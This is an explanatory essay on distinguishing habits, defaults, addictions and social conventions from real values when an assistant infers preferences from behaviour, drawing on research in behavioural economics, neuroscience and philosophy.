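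Suppose the tea drinker's usual brand changes its blend for the worse. Their stored estimates are 1 for tea and 0.8 for coffee, the new blend is worth 0, and each cup moves the tea estimate a twentieth of the way towards that cup's value. After five bad cups the tea estimate is 0.77, so a habit based on stored reward switches to coffee. If the habit is based on repetition, the bad cups strengthen it. A tendency towards tea that starts at 0.90 and moves a twentieth of the way towards 1 with each cup reaches 0.92 after the same five cups. Only drinking something else weakens it, and coffee becomes the stronger tendency after 12 mornings of deliberately choosing coffee. The Brown Daily Herald's *study suggests habits formed by repetition not reward* (2019) draws the same contrast, saying that if habits store value, learning the new value of an outcome should be enough to change them.

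The classic laboratory test for habit is *outcome devaluation*. Researchers train an animal to work for food, then make the food unattractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill. If the animal stops working, it was acting for the food, but if it carries on, it has a habit. Both theories can explain why an animal carries on. In one, the animal relies on a stored estimate of the action's value, which stays high until it works again and gets food it doesn't want. In the other, repetition built the tendency, which never depended on the food.

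Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig show that the repetition model reproduces this result, along with the effect of different reward schedules on how fast habits form. It also explains why people and animals in repeated-choice experiments tend to repeat their last choices regardless of feedback. *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, a related book chapter by Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, adds evidence from the brain. Inactivating particular regions can make an animal's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed, so the two seem to use separate circuits. Yet model-based and model-free learning appear to use largely the same circuits, mostly the goal-directed ones. Stored reward may therefore belong to goal-directed behaviour, in which case habit would come from repetition. This is suggestive, but it depends on matching brain regions across quite different experiments.

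Even habits built by repetition carry information about values, because the repeated actions include deliberate choices. The chapter describes a simulation in which action A was rewarded half the time and action B never was, until the rewards were swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part of the simulated agent soon learned that B was better. The habit still reflected the agent's earlier deliberate choices, and it kept favouring A until the agent had chosen B consistently for some time.

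An assistant can therefore treat an old habit as evidence of what the person valued when they formed it, but only if they chose the action themselves. If someone drank tea for ten years because it was what the office canteen served, the repetition theory predicts an equally strong habit with no preference behind it. An assistant could create such a habit itself by serving tea every day, and then mistake it for a preference.

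### Experiments on people

Some animals keep working for food they no longer want, but this behavior is hard to reproduce in humans. Gardner, Rebar and colleagues (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, report that experiments have not reliably shown human habits outlasting the goals they served, citing de Wit and colleagues (2018) and Gera and colleagues (2023). By contrast, *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* draws on social psychology, animal learning and direct tests to argue that habits do not depend on goals. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (2019) takes a middle position, arguing that insensitivity to outcomes depends on the system that controls habits and is not built into the habits themselves.

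If Gardner and colleagues are right that people readily drop habits that stop serving their goals, the habits people keep are probably still useful to them, and an assistant can learn more from a persistent tendency. The experiments are weak evidence for this view, however, because researchers may have failed to create strong habits in the laboratory, where participants practice a new task for a few sessions rather than repeating it daily for years.

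Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues looked directly for the effect of repetition in *Cognitive Computational Model Reveals Repetition Bias in a Sequential Decision-Making Task*. Seventy participants made four moves through a five-by-five grid within six seconds, trying to get as close as possible to a target number of points. The target varied over 320 trials. Before each trial, the screen showed a ready-made sequence of moves and the points it earned on average. This sequence was the best choice in 44% of trials, but participants used it in 54%.

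Overuse alone doesn't establish a repetition bias, because a ready-made sequence is attractive when people have only six seconds to plan. A growing bias should make people use the sequence more in the second half of the experiment, when its rewards were no better than in the first. Use rose from 53.3% to 55.2%, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and it didn't reliably increase in trials where another sequence was better. Participants did become more likely to start with the first moves of the ready-made sequence, and the average number of different sequences they used fell from 16.9 to 15.3. But they also got better at the task, and those whose range of sequences narrowed most tended to improve most, so some of the narrowing may just be learning.

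The main evidence for a repetition bias is a comparison of statistical models, in which a mixture of reward seeking and repetition best explained participants' choices. The bias varied considerably in strength between participants, and its influence over the course of one experiment seems real but small. Whether the ready-made sequence was the best choice accounted for 47% of the variation in its use, while whether participants were in the first or second half of the experiment accounted for 0.3%.

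### A default that leaves room for planning

A theory of habit also has to explain why people can override habits when enough is at stake. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) propose that habits and flexible planning come from the same mechanism. Their model extends the default policy and KL penalty from the tea drinker model to sequences of choices.

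Planning a sequence is difficult because the best choice now depends on the best choice at the next step, and so on. One shortcut is to remember where one usually ends up from each starting point. But those memories describe the person's current way of behaving, and when the goal changes, the behaviour should change too. Piray and Daw suggest that the brain stores where the *default* policy would lead, and that it uses this one map for every goal. In the simplest case, where only final destinations carry reward and λ = 1, the value v of a situation s is given by

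exp(v(s)) = Σ P0(g|s)·exp(r(g))

Here P0(g|s) is the probability of ending up at destination g under the default policy, and r(g) is the reward there. When the goals change, the person puts in the new rewards and keeps the same probabilities.

A driver can turn left towards the office and the gym, or right towards the market and the park. Out of habit the driver turns left 90% of the time, and after either turn the default is a 50% chance of going to each of the two destinations. On Saturday the market is worth 4 and everywhere else is worth 0. Turning left then has a value of 0, and turning right has a value of ln(½·e⁴ + ½) ≈ 3.3. If we use these values in place of the rewards in the formula for the tea drinker's choices, the driver turns right 76% of the time.

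The driver has replanned for the market without practice, but still sets off towards the office on about one Saturday in four. With no default preference at the first junction, the driver would do this only 3% of the time. If the market were worth 6, the driver would go wrong only 4% of the time even with the 90% habit. In this model, the influence of habit is a matter of degree and shrinks as the stakes rise. This fits everyday slips better than an all-or-nothing switch between habit and planning does.

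Piray and Daw tested the planning method on a simulated tree of choices with seven levels and random penalties. When the default favored no choice over another, the method came close to the path with the lowest total penalty without searching the whole tree. This is good evidence that the method works for planning, but it doesn't show that brains use it.

The model does not specify how the penalty for departing from the default affects the person. Piray and Daw treat it mainly as a consequence of an approximation that makes an otherwise unmanageable calculation easy. They also suggest that it explains why some tasks feel mentally effortful. If the penalty is only a feature of the calculation, the driver who turns right loses nothing. If the driver feels it as effort, then leaving a habit makes them somewhat worse off, and an assistant should take that into account.

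### Habits people have reason to keep

Some habits serve a value by working automatically. A person who wants to stay fit might make a habit of running before work so that they don't have to decide each morning. Habits predict behaviour particularly well on days when people's intentions are weaker than usual, according to the trial protocol *An app with brief behavioural support to promote physical activity*, and so protect the behaviour from lapses in motivation. An assistant that classed the run as merely a default might suggest a lie-in whenever the runner seemed unenthusiastic, which is when the habit is useful. Fitness is the value here and the habit is a tool for it, since a runner whose motivation never failed would still want to run but wouldn't need the habit.

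In other cases the repetition is part of what the person cares about. Someone who has gone to the same Christmas Eve service for forty years may see it as part of who they are. They would not look for a better service elsewhere even with unlimited time and attention, so the tendency meets the definition of a value. Regularity alone doesn't show that a habit is a value, since the same person turns off the lights just as regularly and would happily let a sensor do it.

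Routine can also be comforting whatever its content. Avni-Babad (2011) and Heintzelman and King (2019) link routine to a greater sense of security and meaning in life. These are associations, and people with secure lives may find routines easier to keep. But if routine does provide comfort, a better drink every morning could still leave the tea drinker worse off, because they valued having the same one. Coffee could provide the same comfort once it became routine.

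Economists model habits by letting past consumption change present enjoyment. Suppose a cup of tea is worth 4 + 2S, where S is the share of recent mornings on which the person drank tea, and a cup of coffee is worth 5 + 2(1 − S). Tea is then worth 6 and coffee 5 to someone who has drunk only tea, while tea is worth 4 and coffee 7 to someone who has drunk only coffee.

A lifelong tea drinker enjoys tea more than coffee, so an assistant that serves them coffee for a day makes that day worse, but switching them to coffee permanently eventually makes them better off. If the strength of the tea habit falls by a twentieth each morning, then for the first 14 mornings they enjoy coffee less than they would have enjoyed tea, and they make up the lost enjoyment after 33. Considering only one morning's drink, however carefully, would not reveal this. The tea habit in this example is neither a mistake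 nor a lasting value, and the right treatment depends on how far ahead the assistant should look and whether the person would accept two weeks of less enjoyable breakfasts.

### Whether the cost of leaving is real

All these cases involve some burden in leaving a habit, but they differ in whether the person would feel it. Goldin and Reck (2020) built a model to address this question in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*. They were writing about defaults set by an employer or a government, such as the pension contribution an employee makes unless they ask for a different one, but the same logic applies to defaults set by a person's own past behavior.

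A person stays with a default unless the gain from leaving it is greater than c, the *as-if cost*. They act as though leaving would lower their welfare by c, but it actually lowers it by only ρ·c, where ρ, the *real share*, is between 0 and 1. Unlike the KL penalty, c is the same however far the person moves from the default.

A person with c = 80 who would gain 50 from a different option stays, because 50 is less than 80. If someone else makes them switch and ρ = 0.1, they gain 50, lose 8 and end up 42 better off. If ρ = 1, they lose 80 and end up 30 worse off. They break even at ρ = 0.625. Uncertainty about ρ matters only for people who stay. Someone who stands to gain 100 will switch unprompted and end up at least 20 better off whatever ρ is.

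Different explanations of why people stay with defaults imply different values of ρ:

| Why the person stays | Real share (ρ) |
|---|---|
| They correctly judge that switching takes more effort than it is worth | 1 |
| They overestimate the effort | between 0 and 1 |
| They give future benefits too little weight, multiplying them by β, and know that they will do so again | β |
| They always expect to switch tomorrow and never do | 0 |
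| They never consider the alternatives | 0 |
| They feel that leaving the present state is costly, but would lose nothing by it | 0 |
| They are reluctant to give up what they already have | disputed |

The third row shows how undervaluing future benefits can make the effort of switching seem larger than it is. Suppose switching takes effort worth 40 and brings a future gain of 50, but the person gives future benefits half their proper weight. The gain then feels like 25, so they don't switch. They behave as though switching took effort worth 80, twice the real amount, and a push to switch would leave them 10 better off.

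One testable prediction of the model is that fewer people will actively choose an option as the default moves closer to it, because more of those who want that option will settle for the default. Goldin and Reck point to studies of pension contributions, charitable gifts, taxi tips and office thermostats that fit this pattern. With further assumptions, researchers can use such data to infer how much people value the options and how large c is.

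People's choices can't reveal ρ, the share of the apparent switching cost c that they would actually suffer, because ρ plays no part in the choice. Two people with the same tastes and the same c make the same decision under every possible default, even if one would suffer the whole cost and the other none of it. Learning the psychological mechanism may not settle the value of ρ either. Goldin and Reck cite studies of health insurance in which the apparent cost of switching plans fell from thousands of dollars to hundreds once researchers accounted for inattention, but someone must still decide whether having to pay attention makes a person worse off.

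Researchers could narrow the range with other evidence, such as what people pay to avoid similar paperwork or how they say they feel after switching. But people may misjudge the other paperwork too, and surveys of well-being can miss things that matter. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Rationalizations and mistakes*, find the same ambiguity in people's inertia over health plans and in their failure to take up social programmes.

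### Pension defaults

Goldin and Reck applied the model to new employees at an American firm with a 401(k), a workplace retirement plan. The firm added 50 cents to every dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of pay. For an employee on the median salary of $40,000, the average as-if cost of leaving the default was $2,028. About 60% of employees had a positive as-if cost, and one in ten behaved as though switching would cost more than $6,000.

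If the firm must choose a default between 0% and 15% of pay, 6% is best whatever ρ is. If the firm can also make every employee choose for themselves, this "active choice" is better when less than 8% of the as-if cost is real (about $162 for the median employee), and the 6% default is better above that. These figures come from the 2020 draft. Goldin and Reck's published 2022 version reaches the same general conclusion, that no one can find the best policy without resolving what the cost means for welfare.

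To estimate ρ roughly, Goldin and Reck convert the $162 into time, which comes to more than eight hours of work at the median employee's wage of about $19 an hour. Filling in the form usually takes less than an hour, although comparing the options takes longer. They conclude that the real cost is probably below the threshold, so active choice is probably better. The argument is reasonable for paperwork, but it is based only on time, and people who find financial decisions distressing may mind an hour of them more than losing an hour's wage.

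They also point out that active choice is the riskier policy. Compared with everyone getting their favourite contribution rate at no cost, the 6% default loses between $160 and $200 a year at the median salary, whatever ρ is. Active choice loses nothing if ρ = 0 but $1,760 if ρ = 1. If every value of ρ is equally likely, the average loss is 2.3% of pay for active choice and 0.4% for the default.

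Because both losses are linear in ρ, only the average guess about ρ matters. An employer who is 90% sure that none of the cost is real, and gives a 10% chance that all of it is, has an average guess of 0.1 and should still prefer the 6% default. An assistant deciding whether to push a user out of an old habit is in a similar position if the user's as-if cost is large, so being fairly confident that the discomfort is imaginary isn't enough to justify pushing.

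The calculation assumes that employees who choose for themselves choose well. In Goldin and Reck's calculations, average under-saving of about 7% among these employees was enough to rule out active choice at any value of ρ.

*The Welfare Economics of Default Options in 401k Plans*, by Douglas Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov, suggests the ambiguity matters less. It compared several explanations of default effects, including the effort of opting out, procrastination, inattention and anchoring (a pull towards whatever number people see first). The 2015 version found that the best default hardly changed between explanations, and that minimising the number of people who opt out was a reasonable rule of thumb. Goldin and Reck's results differ only when the firm can also make everyone choose, because Bernheim and his colleagues did not examine how the value of that policy depends on the explanation.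 Some of the Bernheim models in effect set ρ at about 0.01, which on Goldin and Reck's figures would favour active choice.

*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) gives a general rule for small opt-out costs. People accept a default if it is close enough to what they want. Their loss from accepting it grows roughly with the square of the distance, from zero for those who want exactly the default to c, the opt-out cost as they perceive it, for those on the verge of leaving. If people's ideal options are spread evenly around the default, the average loss is a third of c, because the average of x² for x spread evenly between 0 and 1 is ⅓. Accepting the default actually saves each of them a fraction ρ of c. So keeping people at the default is good on average if ρ is greater than ⅓, and encouraging them to leave is better if ρ is smaller.

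The threshold disappears when many people want exactly the same option, as with the 6% contribution that earns the full employer match. Those people lose nothing by accepting a default of 6%, and they save any real cost of choosing. When opt-out costs are small, this saving outweighs every other effect for any ρ above zero. Goldin and Reck still found a threshold of 8% because the as-if costs in their data were large, so many people stay at a default even when they want something quite different.

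This gives an assistant a practical reason to find out how close a user's habit is to what they would choose after careful thought. If it is already close, ρ matters little and the assistant can safely leave the habit alone. If it may be far off, guessing ρ too high or too low can do serious harm.

An assistant also differs from an employer in that it can remove some real switching costs itself. Suppose the whole cost is real for the person with c = 80 and a possible gain of 50. If the cost consists of forms and phone calls, an assistant that handles them leaves the person 50 better off. If it consists of losing a comforting routine, the assistant can't remove it, and switching leaves the person 30 worse off. The person would refuse to switch unaided in both cases, so the assistant needs to know what the cost consists of as well as how much of it is real.

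## Addictions

Habits tend to give way when enough is at stake, but addictions are more persistent. A smoker may throw away a full packet in the morning, intending never to buy another, then walk twenty minutes in the rain at eleven that night and pay more than they can easily afford for cigarettes. An assistant that infers rewards from choices would conclude from the purchase that this person values cigarettes very highly, and would try to help by keeping the house stocked, even though the smoker had meant to quit.

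Giving the person more time to think may not help with an addiction, although it could reveal a hidden preference for coffee in the tea example. A smoker with a craving can use the extra time to work out which shops are still open. Researchers have explained addictive behaviour as a consistent preference, as a mistake, and as a desire that no longer matches the pleasure it brings. How an assistant should act depends on which explanation is right.

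### Addiction as a consistent plan

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, treat the smoker as someone carrying out a plan that takes the future into account. As in the earlier example of the lifelong tea drinker, past consumption affects present enjoyment. The stock of past consumption, S, grows with current consumption, c, and fades at a rate δ:

rate of change of S = c − δS

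A good is potentially addictive for someone if consuming more of it now leads them to consume more later. With cigarettes, this happens when past smoking increases the appeal of the next cigarette by more than it increases that cigarette's full price, which includes future harm. An addiction is harmful if past consumption lowers the person's well-being or earnings, and beneficial if it raises them.

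Suppose a first year of smoking is worth 3 to someone and a year without smoking is worth 0. Once they are hooked, another year of smoking is worth −1, because of tolerance and ill health, and the year they quit is worth −5, after which they are back where they started. Smoking is now unpleasant overall, yet the difference in value between a year of smoking and a year without it has grown from 3 to 4.

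A person who starts gains 3 at once and loses 1 in every later year they carry on. Someone who gives each year 90% of the weight of the year before will never start, because they would lose 4.5 by quitting a year later and even more by carrying on. Someone who gives each year half the weight of the year before will start and never stop, because their weighted losses from carrying on add up to only 1.

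Critics object that real addicts are often miserable. Becker and Murphy reply that people often become addicted because something like a divorce has made them unhappy, and that they would be even unhappier without the drug. The same is true of the impatient smoker in the example, for whom every year of smoking is bad but the year of quitting would be worse.

The best evidence for this theory is that smokers respond to distant consequences. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person in the US had fallen by 34% eleven years after the Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although the harm to them lay decades away. This is good evidence that many people weigh the future when deciding whether to smoke, but weaker evidence about those who carried on. Becker and Murphy accept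 that those smokers may have been more short-sighted.

A more direct test is whether people cut down before an expected price rise, as a planner would. The usual statistical version of this test is unreliable. *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* applied it to aggregate data and got results suggesting that milk, eggs and oranges were rationally addictive too. *Price Isn't Everything*, which follows smoking among pregnant women around changes in state cigarette taxes, warns that smoking may fall before a tax change because of other factors changing at the same time.

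Even clear evidence that people look ahead would not show that their plans are consistent over time, because they can still give the present too much weight whenever it arrives. Piccoli and Tiezzi (2021), in *Rational addiction and time-consistency*, developed a test for consistency and could not reject it among Russian smokers. But their test compares consistent people only with those unaware of their own inconsistency. It does not cover people who know they will break their plans, who are the most likely to ask an assistant for help.

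If Becker and Murphy are right, the assistant should buy the cigarettes, give honest information about the risks, and otherwise leave the smoker alone. Making it easier to quit would also help, though perhaps without getting the smoker to quit for good. If a treatment cut the hardship of a quitting year from 5 to 1, the impatient smoker in the example would quit every other year to enjoy starting again. *From neuroscience to public policy* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2005) mentions that some drug users enter detox for a similar reason, to make the next high more intense.

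The theory also makes a normative assumption about impatience. If each year counts half as much as the last, carrying on is worth −2 to the hooked smoker and stopping for good is worth −5. If each year counts 90% as much, carrying on is worth −10 and the smoker should quit. Becker and Murphy's definition of rationality allows any degree of impatience, though they ask whether someone who ignores the future entirely should be called rational. An assistant that knew exactly how impatient the smoker was would still have to decide whether to be equally impatient on their behalf.

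### Cues and mistakes

*Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2004) starts from the premise that addicts' substance use is often a mistake. Bernheim and Rangel base this on research into a fast brain system that learns to predict rewards. In experiments by Schultz and colleagues, often on monkeys, a cue came a few seconds before a reward. At first the animals' dopamine system responded to the reward, but with experience it responded to the cue instead, and more strongly when the coming reward was larger.

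Addictive drugs act directly on the brain system that predicts pleasure, so it learns to predict far more pleasure than the drug delivers. A familiar bar can then set off a powerful impulse to use the drug. Slower reasoning can sometimes override the impulse but cannot correct the prediction behind it.

In the resulting model, a person chooses what they prefer when in a "cold" mode but always uses the drug when in a "hot" mode. Past use and tempting surroundings make the hot mode more likely. An addict who uses the drug in the cold mode is acting on a real preference, so only some of their use is a mistake.

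The strongest evidence that addicts make mistakes comes from failed attempts to quit. Bernheim and Rangel cite figures for 2000 in which 70% of smokers wanted to quit completely and 41% tried, stopping for at least a day, but only 4.7% stayed off cigarettes for more than three months. Relapses often come after the worst of withdrawal, when a planner has already endured most of the discomfort of quitting. Becker and Murphy's theory could explain some of these relapses as responses to new stress, but probably not so many.

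Other evidence fits both theories. American soldiers who were addicted to heroin or opium in Vietnam relapsed much less after the war than other young male addicts did. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that the veterans encountered fewer drug-related cues at home. Becker and Murphy use the veterans, most of whom quit once they returned, to illustrate how temporary stress can start an addiction.

An assistant that sees only how often someone smokes has the same problem as with the tea drinker. Let h be the probability that the person is in the hot mode on a given evening, and q the probability that they would choose to smoke in the cold mode. They smoke on a fraction h + (1 − h)·q of evenings. Someone who smokes on 80% of evenings might fit any of these descriptions:

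| Probability of the hot mode (h) | Chance of choosing to smoke when cold (q) | Evenings with a cigarette if the hot mode never occurred |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 80% |

Keeping the person away from bars for a month would distinguish these cases only if bars did nothing except cause mistakes. But some people enjoy a cigarette more with a drink and company.

Not every response to a cue is a mistake. *A foundation for cue triggered behavior* gives the example of a picture of a starving child, which triggers a desire to donate. It models such cases as a conflict between a hot self and a cold self, which may have different preferences. Bernheim and Rangel reject that model for addiction. They think the person has one set of preferences and makes a faulty prediction. The neuroscience supports their view best for drugs that act directly on dopamine, and less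 well for activities like shopping or internet use. They note that experts disagree about whether these activities can be clinically addictive.

*Cue-Triggered Addiction and Natural Recovery* points out that the model also lacks an explicit route to natural recovery from addiction, although such recovery is widespread. The paper adds one, in which use becomes less rewarding with age and the person's past experience and expectations strengthen their self-control.

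On the cue-triggered account, an assistant should help the smoker avoid cues and keep to arrangements they made when calm, and give less weight to requests they make during a craving. Making cigarettes more expensive could do harm, because during a craving the smoker will buy them anyway and have less money for everything else. The assistant should also avoid creating cues, since a reminder that the smoker normally orders cigarettes on Fridays could be one.

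### Wanting without liking

Bernheim and Rangel draw on the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who argue that wanting something and liking it are separate processes in the brain. Bernheim and Rangel describe experiments in which researchers used rats' facial expressions to judge how much the animals liked sweet and sour tastes. Neither stimulating nor suppressing the dopamine system changed these expressions. Injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives signals from this system, made rats want rewards more without liking them more. In people, drugs that block dopamine did not change how much pleasure amphetamine and nicotine users reported.

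In experiments by Olds and Milner, rats could press a lever that electrically stimulated their dopamine system. They pressed it 5,000 to 10,000 times in each daily one-hour session, ignored food, water and potential mates, and endured painful shocks to reach it. Standard inverse reinforcement learning would infer that the rats valued the lever above everything else. But if Berridge and Robinson are right, the rats may have got little pleasure from pressing it.

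Berridge and Aldridge distinguish four kinds of utility: how good a person expects something to be, how strongly it drives their choice, how good it feels, and how good they remember it being. They argue that a cue can trigger a craving by changing only the second, which they call *decision utility*. A smoker might expect a cigarette to be worth 2, find it worth 2 and remember it as worth 2, yet choose it over a dinner worth 6.

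On this account the smoker need not be wrong about anything, so telling them how little they enjoy cigarettes would not remove the craving. Bernheim and Rangel quote a description of a heroin user who rushed out to find the drug while knowing it would be disastrous for him. His choice shows his decision utility, and observing more such choices would only measure it more precisely.

Much of this evidence comes from rats, and researchers have to infer the rats' pleasure from their facial expressions. Bernheim and Rangel also note that in most experiments the animals want the same things that they like, so wanting is usually a reasonable guide to liking. People can also value what they don't like. A novelist may dislike almost every hour of writing and still care about the book more than anything else, but an assistant that went by enjoyment would suggest doing something more pleasant. When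 someone keeps choosing something they don't enjoy, the assistant has a reason to ask about it, but not to assume that they should stop.

### An experiment with phones

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measures how much people's phone use differs from what they would choose in advance. It defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, where using something today increases demand for it tomorrow, and self-control problems, where people use more than they would have chosen beforehand.

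The experiment ran from March to July 2020. About 2,000 American adults with Android phones joined through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, and the analysis covered 1,933 of them. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up 153 of the participants' 333 minutes of daily screen time.

For three weeks, a random quarter of the participants could earn $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use of these apps, up to $150. They used the apps 56 minutes less per day, a fall of 39%. Their daily use was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming.

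These participants knew about the payments three weeks in advance. A planner like the one Becker and Murphy describe would have cut down early, to weaken the habit before the paid period began. The participants correctly predicted that the effects of the payments would last, but their early reduction was only 12% of what full foresight implies. They seem to have known that the apps were habit-forming but mostly ignored this when deciding how much to use them.

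Separately, a random 60% of participants could set their own daily time limits for each app. Changes took effect only the next day, although most people could get extra time, usually after a short delay. Nobody was paid to set a limit, yet 78% still had limits in the final weeks that would have restricted their earlier use. Access to the limits reduced use of the six apps by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, but about half of that time moved to other apps on the phone.

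Allcott and colleagues estimate from these results that self-control problems cause 31% of use. In the first three weeks of the limits, use fell by 24 minutes a day, which they take as the direct effect of removing temptation. Using an app less also reduces later demand for it. They estimate that each minute of daily use someone permanently gives up lowers their demand by a further 0.49 minutes, which lowers it by another 0.24, and so on. The total comes to about 48 of the 153 minutes of daily use.

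This calculation assumes that the limits remove temptation completely and do nothing else. Limits that people can postpone probably leave some temptation, so the true share could be higher, and most of the alternative estimates are higher. The calculation also assumes that use changes in proportion to its price and that the habit fades by the same fraction each period.

The model predicts that the effect of the limits should grow as the habit weakens, but the effect shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the last week. The 16% that Allcott and colleagues measured directly is therefore more reliable than the 31%, which depends on the habit continuing to weaken. The participants were also volunteers in the early months of the pandemic, and 88% said the pandemic had increased their phone use. In a policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the share at about one-third, based on the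 same 2020 experiment.

The calculation also makes the normative assumption that what people would choose in advance is what they really want. Even with that assumption, more than two-thirds of the use is worth keeping, so an assistant that blocked the apps completely would take away much that people value. The gains from cutting down also seem modest. The payments slightly improved an index of well-being, mainly through better concentration, and neither the payments nor the limits had a significant effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression.

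Temptation also affects people to very different degrees. In the model, removing it would reduce use by less than 10 minutes a day for 26% of participants and by more than 100 minutes for 13%. A single rule, such as the default limit of 30 minutes a day in Senator Josh Hawley's 2019 bill, would suit few of them.

### Paying to have fewer options

A *commitment device* is a limit that someone sets on their own future choices. Bernheim and Rangel describe strong examples, including locked rehabilitation clinics and disulfiram, a drug that makes people feel ill if they drink alcohol. Someone who expected to always choose well would have no reason to want such a device, so a person who chooses to remove an option probably expects that they would otherwise take it against their own wishes. They resemble the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants the drug but wishes not to act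 on that want.

In the phone experiment, participants were willing to give up $4.20 on average for three more weeks of access to the limits. *SwitchTube* (2026) describes self-control apps as a way for people who don't trust their future selves to delegate their goals to a tool. It reports that stricter tools usually reduce screen time more. This does not show that stricter tools serve people better, since getting rid of the phone would reduce screen time most but would also remove its useful functions.

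Allcott and colleagues discuss evidence from Carrera and colleagues (2021) that people may also accept a commitment device they don't want, either to please the experimenter or because they choose partly at random. Suppose one person in five wants a commitment device, and a quarter of the others say yes out of politeness or confusion. Then 40% accept, and half of those acceptances reveal no conflict.

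Allcott and colleagues reply that their participants kept using limits for 12 weeks, whereas Carrera and colleagues studied a single decision about an unfamiliar contract. Participants who set tighter limits also tended to report more addiction and a stronger wish to cut down. A separate method, based on how much participants valued the payments for using their phones less, implied even larger self-control problems. This is a fairly convincing defence of the overall finding, but the surveys had walked participants through setting limits. That may have created some of the demand for limits, since only 5% of the original sample already used an app to set them.

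Even a sincere commitment shows only that someone opposed a tendency when they made the commitment. A person with an eating disorder might lock the kitchen to stop themselves eating, and the assistant should not help. The absence of a commitment is also weak evidence that someone accepts a tendency, because people who underestimate a temptation see no need to guard against it. In the phone experiment, participants who had neither payments nor limits repeatedly used the apps slightly more than they had predicted.

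### Coffee, hobbies and people

Becker and Murphy's definition of addiction is broad enough to include work, music, religion and other people. The clinical definition Bernheim and Rangel give is narrower and requires compulsive, repeated and unwanted use despite clearly harmful consequences.

Bernheim and Rangel list caffeine among the substances that clinicians generally classify as addictive. A regular coffee drinker who skips a morning may get a headache, so they may want coffee partly to avoid withdrawal. If they enjoy it, sleep well and don't want to stop, their use is neither unwanted nor clearly harmful, and the assistant should make the coffee. But if they have to go without coffee before an operation, the assistant could use what it knows about the dependence and suggest cutting down gradually the week before.

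A consuming hobby can look more like an addiction than coffee does. The questionnaire in the phone experiment asked whether people used their phones for longer than they intended, felt anxious without them, or lost sleep by using them late at night. An amateur astronomer could say yes to the same questions about a telescope, and losing sleep is part of the hobby. Asking how they feel about it the next day would be more informative, because it would distinguish an astronomer who is tired at work but would do the same again from one who keeps breaking promises to be in bed by midnight.

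Attachment to a person can also meet Becker and Murphy's definition. The more time a parent spends with a new baby, the more they may want to spend. A photograph of the baby can set off longing, and separation hurts. An assistant that noticed this pattern and tried to help the parent get over the attachment would make a serious mistake, because the baby is among the things the parent values most.

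Someone who talks to an AI companion for three hours every night might resemble the smoker, the astronomer or the parent. The hours alone are not enough to tell which, and neither is distress when the service is down, since people also miss their friends. Repeated failed attempts to stop, or regret the next morning, would be better reasons to call it an addiction. The companion is badly placed to judge because its own messages can be cues. If it messages the user at eleven every night to say it misses them, the conversation that follows is poor evidence of what the user values.

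## Cultural conventions

Many tendencies depend on what other people do, unlike habits and addictions, which can develop in a person living alone. A driver from Leeds who has kept left for thirty years takes the ferry to Calais and switches to the right without regret. That lack of regret suggests that keeping left is not a value, even though more time, attention and skill would not change how this person drives in Leeds.

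The philosopher David Lewis analysed tendencies like this in his book *Convention* (1969), and *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes his account as still arguably the received view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out his definition. A regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to, and has roughly the same preferences about who does what. Everyone must also prefer that all follow it, provided that at least all but one do. There must be an incompatible alternative that everyone would have preferred all to follow if at least all but one had followed it. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

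### What following a convention reveals

The encyclopedia illustrates the idea with two people who want to meet for dinner and don't mind where. Call them Ann and Ben. Each cell gives Ann's payoff, then Ben's:

| | Ben goes to Luigi's | Ben goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose Ann and Ben have met at Luigi's every Friday for two years. Neither has any reason to go elsewhere alone, but the payoff table would be the same if the restaurants' names were swapped, so Ann goes to Luigi's only because she expects Ben to be there. An assistant that inferred from those hundred Fridays that she prefers Luigi's might book it for her on a night when Ben is at Fabio's.

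Ann may also prefer one restaurant's food. Let b be how much more Luigi's food is worth to her than Fabio's, so b is negative if she prefers Fabio's. If she expects Ben at Luigi's with probability p, going there is worth p + b to her and going to Fabio's is worth 1 − p. She therefore chooses Luigi's whenever b is greater than 1 − 2p. When p = 0.95, that threshold is −0.9, so she could like Fabio's food much better and still always choose Luigi's.

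The hundred Fridays don't even prove that she cares about meeting Ben, because someone who just loved Luigi's would have the same record. Better evidence would be a Friday when she expects Ben at Fabio's and follows him there, as the driver from Leeds follows the French. That would show that she cares more about company than about which restaurant she goes to, but not whether b is positive or negative.

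To get closer to b, we can ask whether Ann would want to switch if Ben were just as happy to. Dinner together is worth 1 + b to her at Luigi's and 1 at Fabio's, so the value of Ben's company cancels out and her answer depends only on her own taste. For a convention that a whole society follows, the corresponding question is what the person would want if everyone else switched.

### Conventions, norms and convictions

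Breaking some shared practices draws other people's disapproval. Bicchieri (2014), in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, calls these practices social norms and distinguishes them from conventions. People have an immediate interest in following a convention once others follow it. A social norm may require something that is not in their immediate interest, such as paying their share when others would cover it. In Bicchieri's theory, people follow a social norm if they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. Praise, gossip and exclusion often encourage people to comply.

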